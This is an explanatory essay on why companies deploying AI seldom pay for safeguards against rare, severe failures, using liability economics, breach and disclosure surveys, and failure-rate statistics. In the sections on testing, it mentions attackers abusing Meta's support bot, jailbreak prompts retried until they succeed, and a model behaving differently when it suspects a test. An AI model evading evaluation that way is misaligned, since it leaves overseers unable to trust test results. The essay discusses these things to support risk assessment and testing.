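# Why companies that deploy AI rarely price hidden risks until harm occurs

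## What it means for a deployer to price a hidden AI risk

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop large general-purpose models and sell access to them. A company that develops such a model and supplies it to others is a *provider*. A company or public body that uses somebody else's model in its own product or work, such as a bank, airline, hospital, shop or government office, is a *deployer*. The people whom the deployer's system serves or affects rarely have a contract with the provider, and some have none with the deployer either.

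Critics often complain that deployers do little about rare, serious failures until one has hurt somebody. On this view, deployers pay nothing extra for a safer model, and they test and insure only against what has already gone wrong. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what deployers do and partly on what they ought to do. Economics has a fairly definite answer about what they ought to do, and an American judge expressed it as a formula in 1947.

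The EU's AI Act divides the chain a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. A firm that builds another company's model into a system and markets it under its own name is a "downstream provider". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accordingly counts three tiers: model providers, system providers and deployers. One firm is often both a system provider and a deployer, and in both roles it depends on a model it did not make, so "deployer" can refer to either.

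### A support agent and its failures

AI now commonly handles routine customer service queries faster and more cheaply than a call centre, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told people and ordered it to pay C$812.02. The decision does not name the chatbot's maker.

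That failure cost Air Canada little. The airline learned of the error from a complaint, admitted the "misleading words" and made a note to update the chatbot. For errors this small, waiting for complaints may be a sensible policy.

Other failures stay hidden longer and do more damage. In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that by June outsiders had used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Messages seen by the news site *404 Media* suggested that the weakness was already several months old. (Meta is both provider and deployer here, so no separate supplier was involved.) A *latent risk* is a possible harm that is already present in a system but has not yet appeared in use.

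Ordinary testing can easily miss a hidden risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that developers evaluate language models on far fewer inputs than users later send, so a behaviour that never occurs in evaluation or beta testing can still appear after launch. If an agent fails badly on one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries will miss the failure 99 times out of 100. A service that handles 100,000 queries a week will more likely than not encounter it in the first week.

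A *tail risk* is a loss that is very unlikely in any one year but very large if it happens. Latent risks and tail risks overlap but are not the same. The chatbot's bad fare advice was hidden until a customer acted on it, but the loss was trivial, whereas a fire in a data centre is a tail risk that everybody knows about. Losses from cyber incidents show how long a tail can be. The research firm Cyentia's *IRIS 2022* (2022) put the typical reported cost of an event at $266,000 and the largest single loss at $12 billion, with one event in twenty costing $52 million or more. The average event therefore costs at least $2.6 million, about ten times the typical one, so a manager who budgets for the typical event leaves out most of the expected loss.

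*Expected loss*, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, is the usual way to compare frequent small losses with rare large ones. (The AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but does not specify how to combine them.) A *precaution* is any costly step that lowers the probability or size of a harm.

### Ways to price a risk

A deployer *prices* a risk when it lets a possible loss change a decision before the loss occurs. A manager who doesn't let an AI support agent handle refunds because something might go wrong has priced the risk roughly, even without a formal calculation.

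A deployer can start by paying more for a safer model. To do that, it has to know which models are safer, which is part of the case for outside audits of the leading developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that if it were clearer who owns AI-related risk, downstream businesses would have a financial reason to prefer audited models. They would also need to be free to switch, and applications built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another, a form of lock-in described in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

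A deployer can test the system on its own cases before launch. Testing provides information, which is useful only if a bad result would change what the deployer does next. The deployer can also add safeguards. Some make harm less likely, such as a second check before the agent alters an account, and others limit how large the harm can be, such as a cap on what the agent may pay out in a day.

Insurance moves the loss to somebody else without making it smaller or less likely, for a fee that normally exceeds the expected loss. In an example from The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, a merchant pays $25,000 to cover average losses of at most $20,000 and may still benefit, because the alternative is a small chance of losing $1 million. Insurance also gives the insured less reason to take care, which economists call *moral hazard*. The deployer may instead carry the risk itself and hold reserves.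 Reserves suit frequent losses but suit tail risks badly, because a company that sets aside the expected loss every year will have saved only a tiny part of the actual loss when it occurs.

Lastly, the deployer can narrow the use, for example by letting the agent answer questions but not access accounts, or refuse it and keep people on the phones. A refusal doesn't appear in a safety budget, so anyone trying to measure this kind of pricing can easily overlook it.

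### When a precaution is worth its cost

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker whose propeller pierced her hull, and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had been gone for twenty-one hours. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was at fault for the bargee's absence. Hand wrote that the owner was liable if the burden of adequate precautions (*B*) was less than the probability that the barge would break away (*P*) multiplied by the injury if she did (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. He thought it fair to require a man aboard during working hours because the harbor was so crowded, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

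Lawyers now apply this reasoning to AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of harm from an AI agent that acts at scale without human review. It concludes that no responsible director could authorise such an agent without some means to limit and revoke its authority. But when a harm is rare, the decision also depends heavily on its probability, *P*.

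The economist's version is more exact. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes *x* for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* for the harm. The best level of care is the one that makes the total

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

as small as possible. Here *h* is the whole harm, whoever suffers it. That includes *third-party harm*, meaning harm to people who are neither customers nor contract partners of the company that caused it. In plain words, a precaution is worth buying when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, counting everyone's harm.

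*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* objects that adding up burdens and losses across people rests on a contested ethical view. It proposes comparing them person by person, starting with whoever bears the highest burden and whoever faces the highest expected loss. A single loss of $20 million and 20,000 losses of $1,000 would then no longer be equivalent. The simple total also assumes that people are indifferent to risk, which is false of most people who face ruin. Both objections concern how to weigh harm, and neither gives a deployer a reason to leave out harm to other people.

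### A $20 million example

As an invented example, suppose a deployer's AI support agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 million harm, for example by giving thieves access to many customer accounts. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the chance would reduce that loss by $10,000 a year. If it costs $8,000 a year, it is worth buying, because the net expected benefit is $2,000 a year.

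| Yearly figures | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Safeguard at $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Same safeguard at $12,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 |

A precaution is worth buying only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. If the same safeguard cost $12,000, it would be a waste, because it prevents only $10,000 of harm. A careless reader of Hand's formula would still approve it by comparing its price with the full expected loss of $20,000.

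If the deployer must choose between spending $8,000 and spending nothing, $8,000 is still the better choice, though readers who know information security may find it too much. It is 40% of the expected loss, and a well-known model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb implies, as summarized by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), that a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of the expected loss on protection. For the kinds of safeguard that Gordon and Loeb worked through, the ceiling is about 37%. It doesn't hold in general, because Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases within their framework where the best level comes close to 50%. The ceiling also assumes that a firm can adjust its spending dollar by dollar. If the deployer could do that with this safeguard, along one of Gordon and Loeb's own curves, its best outlay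 would be around $4,650.

The same calculation applies when a deployer decides whether to refuse a use. Shavell separates how much care to take in an activity from how much of the activity to do, which depends on both the cost of care and the harm that remains. Even with the safeguard, the agent costs $18,000 a year in precaution and expected harm. If it is worth less than that to the business after its other costs, the deployer should not run it.

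Yet a deployer may well decline to buy the safeguard. If it would have to pay for only half of the harm, the $8,000 purchase saves it only $5,000, and it must bear at least 80% of the loss to break even. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the general argument that firms set their budget for checking AI output by the share of the harm they pay for, and that the budget collapses as that share nears zero. A manager who treats a 1 in 1,000 chance as zero sees no gain from the safeguard. An insured deployer whose premium stays the same with or without it would be spending $8,000 to save its insurer money.

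A deployer that skips the safeguard will seldom learn from experience that this was a mistake, because it has a 99% chance of going the next ten years without the harm. The loss becomes visible only across many firms. If a thousand such deployers bought the safeguard, they would together spend $8 million a year and prevent an average of $10 million a year in harm. If they all use the same model, the harm may also occur at many of them at once. Such *correlated losses* don't change the average, but they are much harder for an insurer to cover.

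### When spending little is the right answer

A small safety budget is not necessarily a sign of neglect. If the chance in the example were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would drop to $2,000 a year. The safeguard would then save $1,000 and cost $8,000, and a deployer that turned it down would have priced the risk correctly. The break-even point is a chance of 1 in 1,250, so the safeguard is worth buying at 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 2,000. The owner of a young AI product probably could not tell from its record of past use which of those two chances applies.

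Firms had a reputation for spending too little on cybersecurity when Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND examined what incidents cost them. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reported that the typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly a typical company's yearly budget for information security, and that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. Romanosky thought companies were minimising their costs, like anyone else, and could hardly be begrudged for it. His findings make it hard to infer underpricing from low spending alone. However, they measure costs to the companies, while the benchmark also counts harm to victims, and Romanosky granted that a breach may be bad for its victims without changing how the company behaves.

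Showing that deployers underprice a risk takes evidence that they pass up precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent, or evidence of something that would make them do so. There are several possible causes. Deployers may be unable to learn about a model's rare failures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that knowledge of risks stays with single members of the supply chain, probably because of commercial confidentiality. Managers may misjudge small chances. Much of the loss may fall on other people. The loss may also exceed everything the company owns, which makes the company *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it may cause and so not concerned enough to prevent it. Customers and investors may punish a harm too weakly or too late. Insurers may charge careful and careless firms the same. Provider and deployer may each leave the safety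 work to the other, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party not exposed to liability will tend to underinvest. Where such causes are strong, the alternative to waiting for harm is an *advance rule*, a legal duty that applies before anything has gone wrong. California has one for customer service. PYMNTS reports that from January 2027, a business must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back.

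## What deployers spend, test and disclose before anything goes wrong

Deployers take precautions against some AI risks before anyone is hurt, mainly by limiting what AI systems may do on their own. Far fewer say they test those systems for hidden failures or know their suppliers' models well. Almost nothing is known about whether they pay more for a safer model. It is therefore too strong to say that deployers rarely take precautions in general, though "rarely" describes some particular precautions fairly well.

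The evidence comes mostly from surveys and annual reports, and it has weaknesses. Companies are describing their own conduct, often to a firm with something to sell. IBM sells security software, the consulting firm McKinsey sells advice, and Gallagher, whose survey of more than 1,200 businesses is reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag* (2026), is an insurance broker. None of the studies compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so they can show how common a precaution is but not how common it should be.

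### What companies tell their shareholders

American public companies must file an annual report, the Form 10-K, that lists the most significant risks to their business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings for AI terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. The rise was steeper among the large companies in the S&P 500, from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*.

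Much of the AI risk that companies disclose has little to do with their own AI systems harming people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 risk sentences from 50 companies and found that legal risks (new regulation, compliance costs, lawsuits) and competitive risks (falling behind in AI) came up most. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. A company that fears deepfake fraud or a faster rival counts as disclosing AI risk even if it deploys no AI.

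Companies tend to be vague about their own use of AI. Cognizant, an IT services firm, was more concrete than most when it told investors that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias can be "complex, costly, and potentially impact our profit margins".

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to measure the vagueness by having a language model label every passage about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what they call substantive disclosure, which describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A statement that the company had set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the AI Act by a given date would qualify, but a remark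 that AI regulation may affect compliance would not. Since 2023, about one in ten of the reports that mention AI risk has met this standard, so companies are writing much more about the subject at roughly the same level of detail.

Jaworski and Sutton warn against reading 4.3% as the share of companies that manage the risk. A company with good controls may have sound reasons not to describe them, because being specific can create legal liability or alarm investors, and for other companies AI may not matter much yet. The number of incidents in the reports is likewise not a measure of how much harm has occurred. The classifier flagged past AI incidents in seven of the 9,821 reports, and when the researchers read the passages, only four reports described a real one. They attribute the low count to companies mostly reporting incidents elsewhere.

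Disclosures about boards have the same limitation. The shareholder adviser ISS reviewed the documents that more than 3,000 US companies send to shareholders before annual votes and found that 245, or about 8%, disclosed any board-level oversight of AI (Morrison, 2026, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*). Some of the others presumably have oversight that they don't mention. A survey of 130 executives, summarised in *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026), found that many large companies have adopted formal AI principles but apply them unevenly. Boards evidently know that AI carries risks, but other evidence is needed to show what they do about them.

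### Testing, access controls and named owners

IBM (2025) announced that 13% of organisations had reported a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked AI access controls, which are rules about who or what may use a model and its data. The Ponemon Institute, which did the research, studied 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach of some kind, so the 13%, about 78 organisations, doesn't show how common AI breaches are among companies in general.

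The 2026 edition covered 602 breached organisations. The share with a security incident involving an AI model or application rose to 21%, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the study. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls, and that only 40% of the whole sample used them. If both questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI breach also lacked the controls. This is more telling than the 92% because it concerns companies that had not yet had an AI breach, though some of them may have had little AI to protect.

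Ponemon also asked about other ways of governing AI. Emerging Europe sets the two years side by side:

| Share of breached organisations reporting | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Employee training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI tools | 34% | 29% |
| Red teaming | 22% | 25% |
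| A finished AI governance policy | 37% | 32% |

Red teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its failures before anybody else does. It is the closest item in the table to a search for hidden risks. A quarter of organisations do it, and it is the only item that rose. The researchers draw a new sample each year, so the falls in other items don't show that any particular company relaxed its controls.

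It is hard to say how far these shares apply to other companies. The sample is not random, and the researchers think it leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. If so, the true shares could be lower. But every company in the sample has had a breach, so these companies may be more careless than average, or they may have improved their controls afterwards. Emerging Europe also points out that IBM sells some of the tools that the findings support.

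McKinsey's surveys are not limited to companies that have had a breach. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and asked users of AI which of its risks their organisations were working to mitigate. Fewer than 60% selected any single risk from a list of 15. This was true even of the "high performers", the 92 respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and with "significant" value. But the high performers were much more likely than the rest to be working on unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. This may be because taking care improves results, or because companies that use AI more heavily have more to guard against.

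McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a separate survey of about 500 organisations, compares the risks they consider relevant with those they are actively mitigating. Inaccuracy was a highly relevant risk for 74% of respondents and cybersecurity for 72%. For almost every risk, fewer organisations were actively mitigating it than considered it relevant, and the gap was especially wide for privacy and intellectual property. The gap alone doesn't prove neglect, since some of the missing precautions may cost more than they are worth.

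The same survey offers some evidence that naming an owner for AI governance helps. Organisations that had made somebody clearly responsible for it averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. Ownership may not explain the whole difference, because companies that take governance seriously are also more likely to appoint somebody. And since the scale measures governance, having an owner may itself raise the score.

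Staff also use AI tools that their company hasn't approved, and a company can hardly price the risk of a tool it doesn't know about. In the 2026 IBM study, 43% of organisations reported security incidents involving unapproved tools, up from 20% a year earlier, and only 29% regularly audited for them.

### Relying on the supplier's word

One would expect deployers in finance to know what AI they are running, because supervisors ask them about it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), in October 2026. About 100 firms completed it, reporting on themselves. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to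 the firms.

Only 24% of the firms said that they knew these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. These figures come from *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the *Financial Times*. The previous edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), asked 118 firms about all the AI they used, and 34% claimed a complete understanding while 46% claimed only a partial one. Because the questions differ, the two surveys don't show that understanding has declined. In both, only a minority of firms claimed an in-depth or complete understanding, even though the industry is supervised.

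A company can rely on a supplier's assurances and still have priced the risk. A provider can test a model once for all its customers, which is much cheaper than having a hundred banks repeat the work. But the arrangement is only as good as the assurances. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) describes a call for minimum standards for third-party AI providers, which came out of discussions with regulated firms in late 2025. This is some evidence that buyers want firmer assurance, but it is weaker evidence than an order for an audit, since a firm that asks for a standard isn't offering to pay for the checking.

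### Where companies hold back

The same financial firms are much more cautious about what they let AI do, and the limits they set count as pricing the risk. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that 86% of firms in the 2026 survey used AI. According to 凤凰网, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater refuse to let AI make trading decisions on its own.

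Testing before launch is also more common in finance than the general surveys suggest. Bank staff who want to introduce a model usually have to get it past a separate risk team, which first has someone independent validate it. Participants at the Bank of England roundtables complained that cautious risk teams and traditional validation methods were slowing the adoption of AI. The FCA runs a scheme called AI Live Testing and draws on it for the examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026).

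Companies outside finance also show signs of restraint. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to McKinsey's trust survey called security and risk concerns the top barrier to scaling AI agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty or technical limits. Only about 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, so more than half of the sample must have named risk as the top barrier without reporting an incident themselves, though they may well have heard about incidents elsewhere. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found that large listed companies in Europe described tighter controls and limits on data use as prerequisites for expanding generative AI.

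It is less certain how much of this is caution about harm. Companies can cite "security concerns" as a respectable reason for not expanding an agent that works poorly or isn't worth the money, and only 37% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit. Nor are companies holding back very much. Among those with revenues above $1 billion, the share scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. If a company would have restricted an agent anyway because it makes too many ordinary mistakes, the restriction is little evidence of how the company treats rare ones.

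Another piece of contrary evidence, from IBM, is weaker than it looks. IBM (2026) reported that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models can do in cyberattacks, compared with 64% that planned to do so after a breach, and presented this as a sign that organisations are starting to act on future risk. However, the 64% refers to the full sample, while the 85% refers only to the 356 organisations, out of 456 that answered a follow-up survey, that had heard of such models. Of all 456, about 66% were known to be planning an increase, which is close to the share after a breach. These figures also measure plans rather than spending, and the plans concern attackers who use AI, not failures of the deployer's own system.

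### Whether buyers pay for a safer model

The purchasing records that would show whether deployers pay for safety do not seem to be public. The best evidence would be a list of who bought each of two models of similar ability, where one had a better safety record and a higher price. Records of deployers switching providers after a bad test result would also be useful.

The closest surveys cover other questions about money. Tinkoff and colleagues found that one organisation in five had limited its use of AI because of operating costs, and that 32% had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. They give no figure for companies that changed provider because of safety. Deployers react to the cost of AI, but there is no comparable evidence that they react to differences in safety between providers.

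Some buyers may have little choice of supplier. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British financial firms reported, according to 凤凰网. A bank willing to pay for a safer supplier may find only two alternatives, without evidence that either is safer.

Buying a different model may not always be the right choice. In the 2026 breach study, IBM found similar rates of AI security incidents whether organisations used open-source models or a vendor's. The most common causes were compromised software connected to the model and badly configured cloud services. Against these failures, a deployer gains more from securing its own systems than from paying a premium for the model. The comparison is rough because it doesn't rank models by safety and covers outside attacks rather than a model's own rare errors.

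The most direct statement of willingness to pay comes from a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, in which businesses said they would pay for insurance against AI risks. Their answers didn't commit them to buying it, so they don't establish how much cover businesses actually buy. Even buying cover would not show demand for a safer model.

### Neglect or sound judgement

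Low figures for testing and controls, like small safety budgets, can reflect either neglect or sound judgement. Many deployers may use AI for tasks such as drafting routine emails, where a red team would waste money. A general survey counts them together with deployers whose systems could do serious damage.

The small number of reported incidents is probably evidence of sound judgement about frequent, minor failures, but it is almost no evidence of sound judgement about tail risks. In the earlier example, a deployer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 million harm, and an $8,000 safeguard was worth buying. Among 500 such deployers, there is a 61% chance that none caused the harm in the past year. A survey would then find no serious incidents and few safeguards, even though all 500 companies could be making a mistake.

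A better test is whether precautions increase with the stakes. In British finance they do in one respect, because firms that use agents widely still prevent nearly all of them from making independent decisions. But the same firms mostly rely on suppliers' assurances about third-party systems, which make up over half of the AI that matters most to them. They restrict what an agent is allowed to do, which they can observe, but trust the behaviour of a model they can't inspect. This is the closest the survey evidence comes to showing a risk that deployers leave unpriced. Whether they could do much better depends on how much a customer can find out about a supplier's model.

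## What a deployer can learn about a model's rare failures

A deployer's main evidence about a model is its own experience with it. Each day that an AI agent serves customers without trouble adds to the record, which soon becomes a good guide to common failures but is a very poor guide to rare ones.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, independently of every other use. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, one looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

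(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* uses without a failure, a deployer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

A deployer with 3,000 clean uses can only just rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses would still produce the same clean record 22% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean uses. A service that handles 100,000 queries a week reaches that number in three weeks, so a large deployer can learn a lot about failures of single queries if it notices them.

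A deployer can learn little from its own record about large harms that happen only once in many years. In the $20 million example, where the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 each year, the deployer has a 99.7% chance of going three years without it. If the yearly chance were 1 in 2,000, at which the $8,000 safeguard isn't worth buying, it would have a 99.85% chance, so three years without harm wouldn't let the deployer tell which risk it faces. To rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 years without the harm, which is longer than any company has existed.

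Suppose a thousand deployers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a particular harm. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes it within a single year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In three years, the firms accumulate 3,000 years of experience between them, but no single firm has the information from all of it.

Even the pooled record gives only a rough estimate of a deployer's yearly chance of harm. Three harms in 3,000 deployer-years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance anywhere between about 1 in 4,800 and 1 in 340. That range includes the safeguard's break-even point of 1 in 1,250.

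A deployer can do better by watching for smaller errors that come before the large one. Thieves can't get into thousands of accounts unless the agent first lets them into one. The deployer can also separately test the parts that would have to fail together, such as the agent and a second check on its decisions. If each part passes 3,000 tests, the limit on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. But a trick that fools the agent may well fool the check too, so the deployer can't simply multiply the two limits and conclude that both parts will fail together less than once in a million times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes an earlier result that doesn't assume independent failures. It adds the tests together instead of multiplying the limits, so 6,000 clean tests support a limit of only about 1 in 2,000 for both parts failing together.

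### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three assumes that future use will resemble past use. With AI systems that is often false.

Some failures need a trigger. Ordinary customers of Meta's support assistant had no reason to ask it for someone else's account, so a long record of their conversations would have revealed little about what it did when thieves asked. Attackers can also send the same prompt many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones of Anthropic and his coauthors sampled the same prompts repeatedly and found that many prompts that seem not to work have a small chance of succeeding on each attempt. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, an attacker who sends the prompt 3,000 times has a 95% chance of success.

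A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, there is a limit to what tests can reveal, however many are run. Live use has an advantage here because there is no test to detect.

When the provider updates the model, the deployer should restart its record of failures, or at least give the old one less weight. The new version may be safer or more dangerous, and the deployer can't tell which from the old record. The same problem arises when the deployer puts the model to a new use. An agent's clean record of answering questions about opening hours doesn't show whether it can move money safely.

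Also, a clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. Jake Moffatt complained to Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount, but a customer wrongly told that no discount existed would probably have paid the full fare and never learned of the error.

### Better tests

A deployer can learn more from deliberate testing than from waiting, but running large numbers of standard prompts is an inefficient way to test. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts, which is more than enough for that, but it is nearly useless at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that fails at that rate is 77% as likely to pass all 520 prompts as one that fails half as often, so a pass is only weak evidence that a model is the safer of the two.

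An attempt by skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a benchmark prompt. In one of Kaur's examples, which uses assumed rather than measured percentages, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the 1 in 1,000 rate. A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough, because a red team that breaks safe models equally often provides no evidence of whether a model is safe.

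Another approach is to forecast rare failures from a small sample. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. They then take the ten riskiest queries, fit a line to how the risk grows towards the extreme, and extend the line to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their estimates for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is useful, though an error of that size can still change whether the $8,000 safeguard is worth buying. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those in actual use, and it requires someone to name the behaviour in advance.

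Finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour remains difficult too. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that do this, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears, then training a copy on those examples. The baseline needs a large number of samples when the behaviour is rare, so a provider can use it more easily than most of its customers can.

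### Why safety may earn no premium

A provider that has done this work can charge for it only if customers can recognise the result. "The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 article by George Akerlof, describes this problem in the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from lemons (bad cars) will pay only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. This lowers the average quality and therefore the price, which drives out more good cars.

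AI providers can choose how safe to make their products, so the same logic applies to safety spending. Suppose a safer model would save a deployer $10,000 a year in expected losses and cost the provider an extra $4,000 a year per customer. If deployers could recognise the safer model, any premium between those two figures would leave both sides better off. If they can't, and half the models on sale are of the safer kind, they will pay at most $5,000 extra for any model. A provider that skips the safety work can charge the same premium and save the $4,000. As more providers do this, the share of safer models shrinks, and once it drops below 40%, the premium no longer covers the cost of safety. Eventually no provider offers the safer model, even though deployers would have paid for one they could recognise.

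A provider with good test results can try to escape this by publishing them, and customers may then suspect the worst of any provider that doesn't. Publishing works only if customers can check the results. Akerlof also assumed that the seller knows the car's quality. A provider may know hardly more than its customers about its model's rarest failures. In that case, customers can't learn about those failures from what it publishes, and the money is better spent on finding them.

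### What providers disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, 17 fewer than a year earlier. Some of the fall reflects changes to the index, which made several indicators stricter and added four companies. Two of the added companies, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score at 14, while IBM scored 95. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

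A company can score well by describing a dangerous model fully, so the index can't be used to judge which model is safer. But one of its findings bears on the lemons argument. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, especially about how they build their models. Perhaps business customers ask for information and get it, in which case the market would be rewarding openness. With only four companies, though, one or two high scorers could account for much of the gap.

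A deployer choosing a model can also read its *system card*, the provider's description of a new model and the tests it ran before release. The card lists the dangers the provider looked for and often compares the model with its predecessor, but it doesn't give the failure rate in the deployer's own service, because the provider hasn't tested that service.

The results can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero results and found that developers were counting different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. Some results are reported without the number of trials, which the rule of three requires.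 Under that rule, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% after 30 independent trials with no failures, and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000.

A provider may also be right about a risk without having shown it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". A bank's purchasing department usually lacks the specialists and non-public material that METR had.

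### Testing once for everyone

Suppose a thorough test of the model in the $20 million example costs $500,000 and finds a flaw, and that fixing the flaw costs little and halves the chance of harm. The fix is worth $10,000 a year to each deployer, so no single deployer would pay for the test. If all 1,000 ran it anyway, they would spend $500 million to find the same flaw. If the provider runs it once and shares the result, the test costs $500 per deployer, and the fix prevents an average of $10 million in total harm a year.

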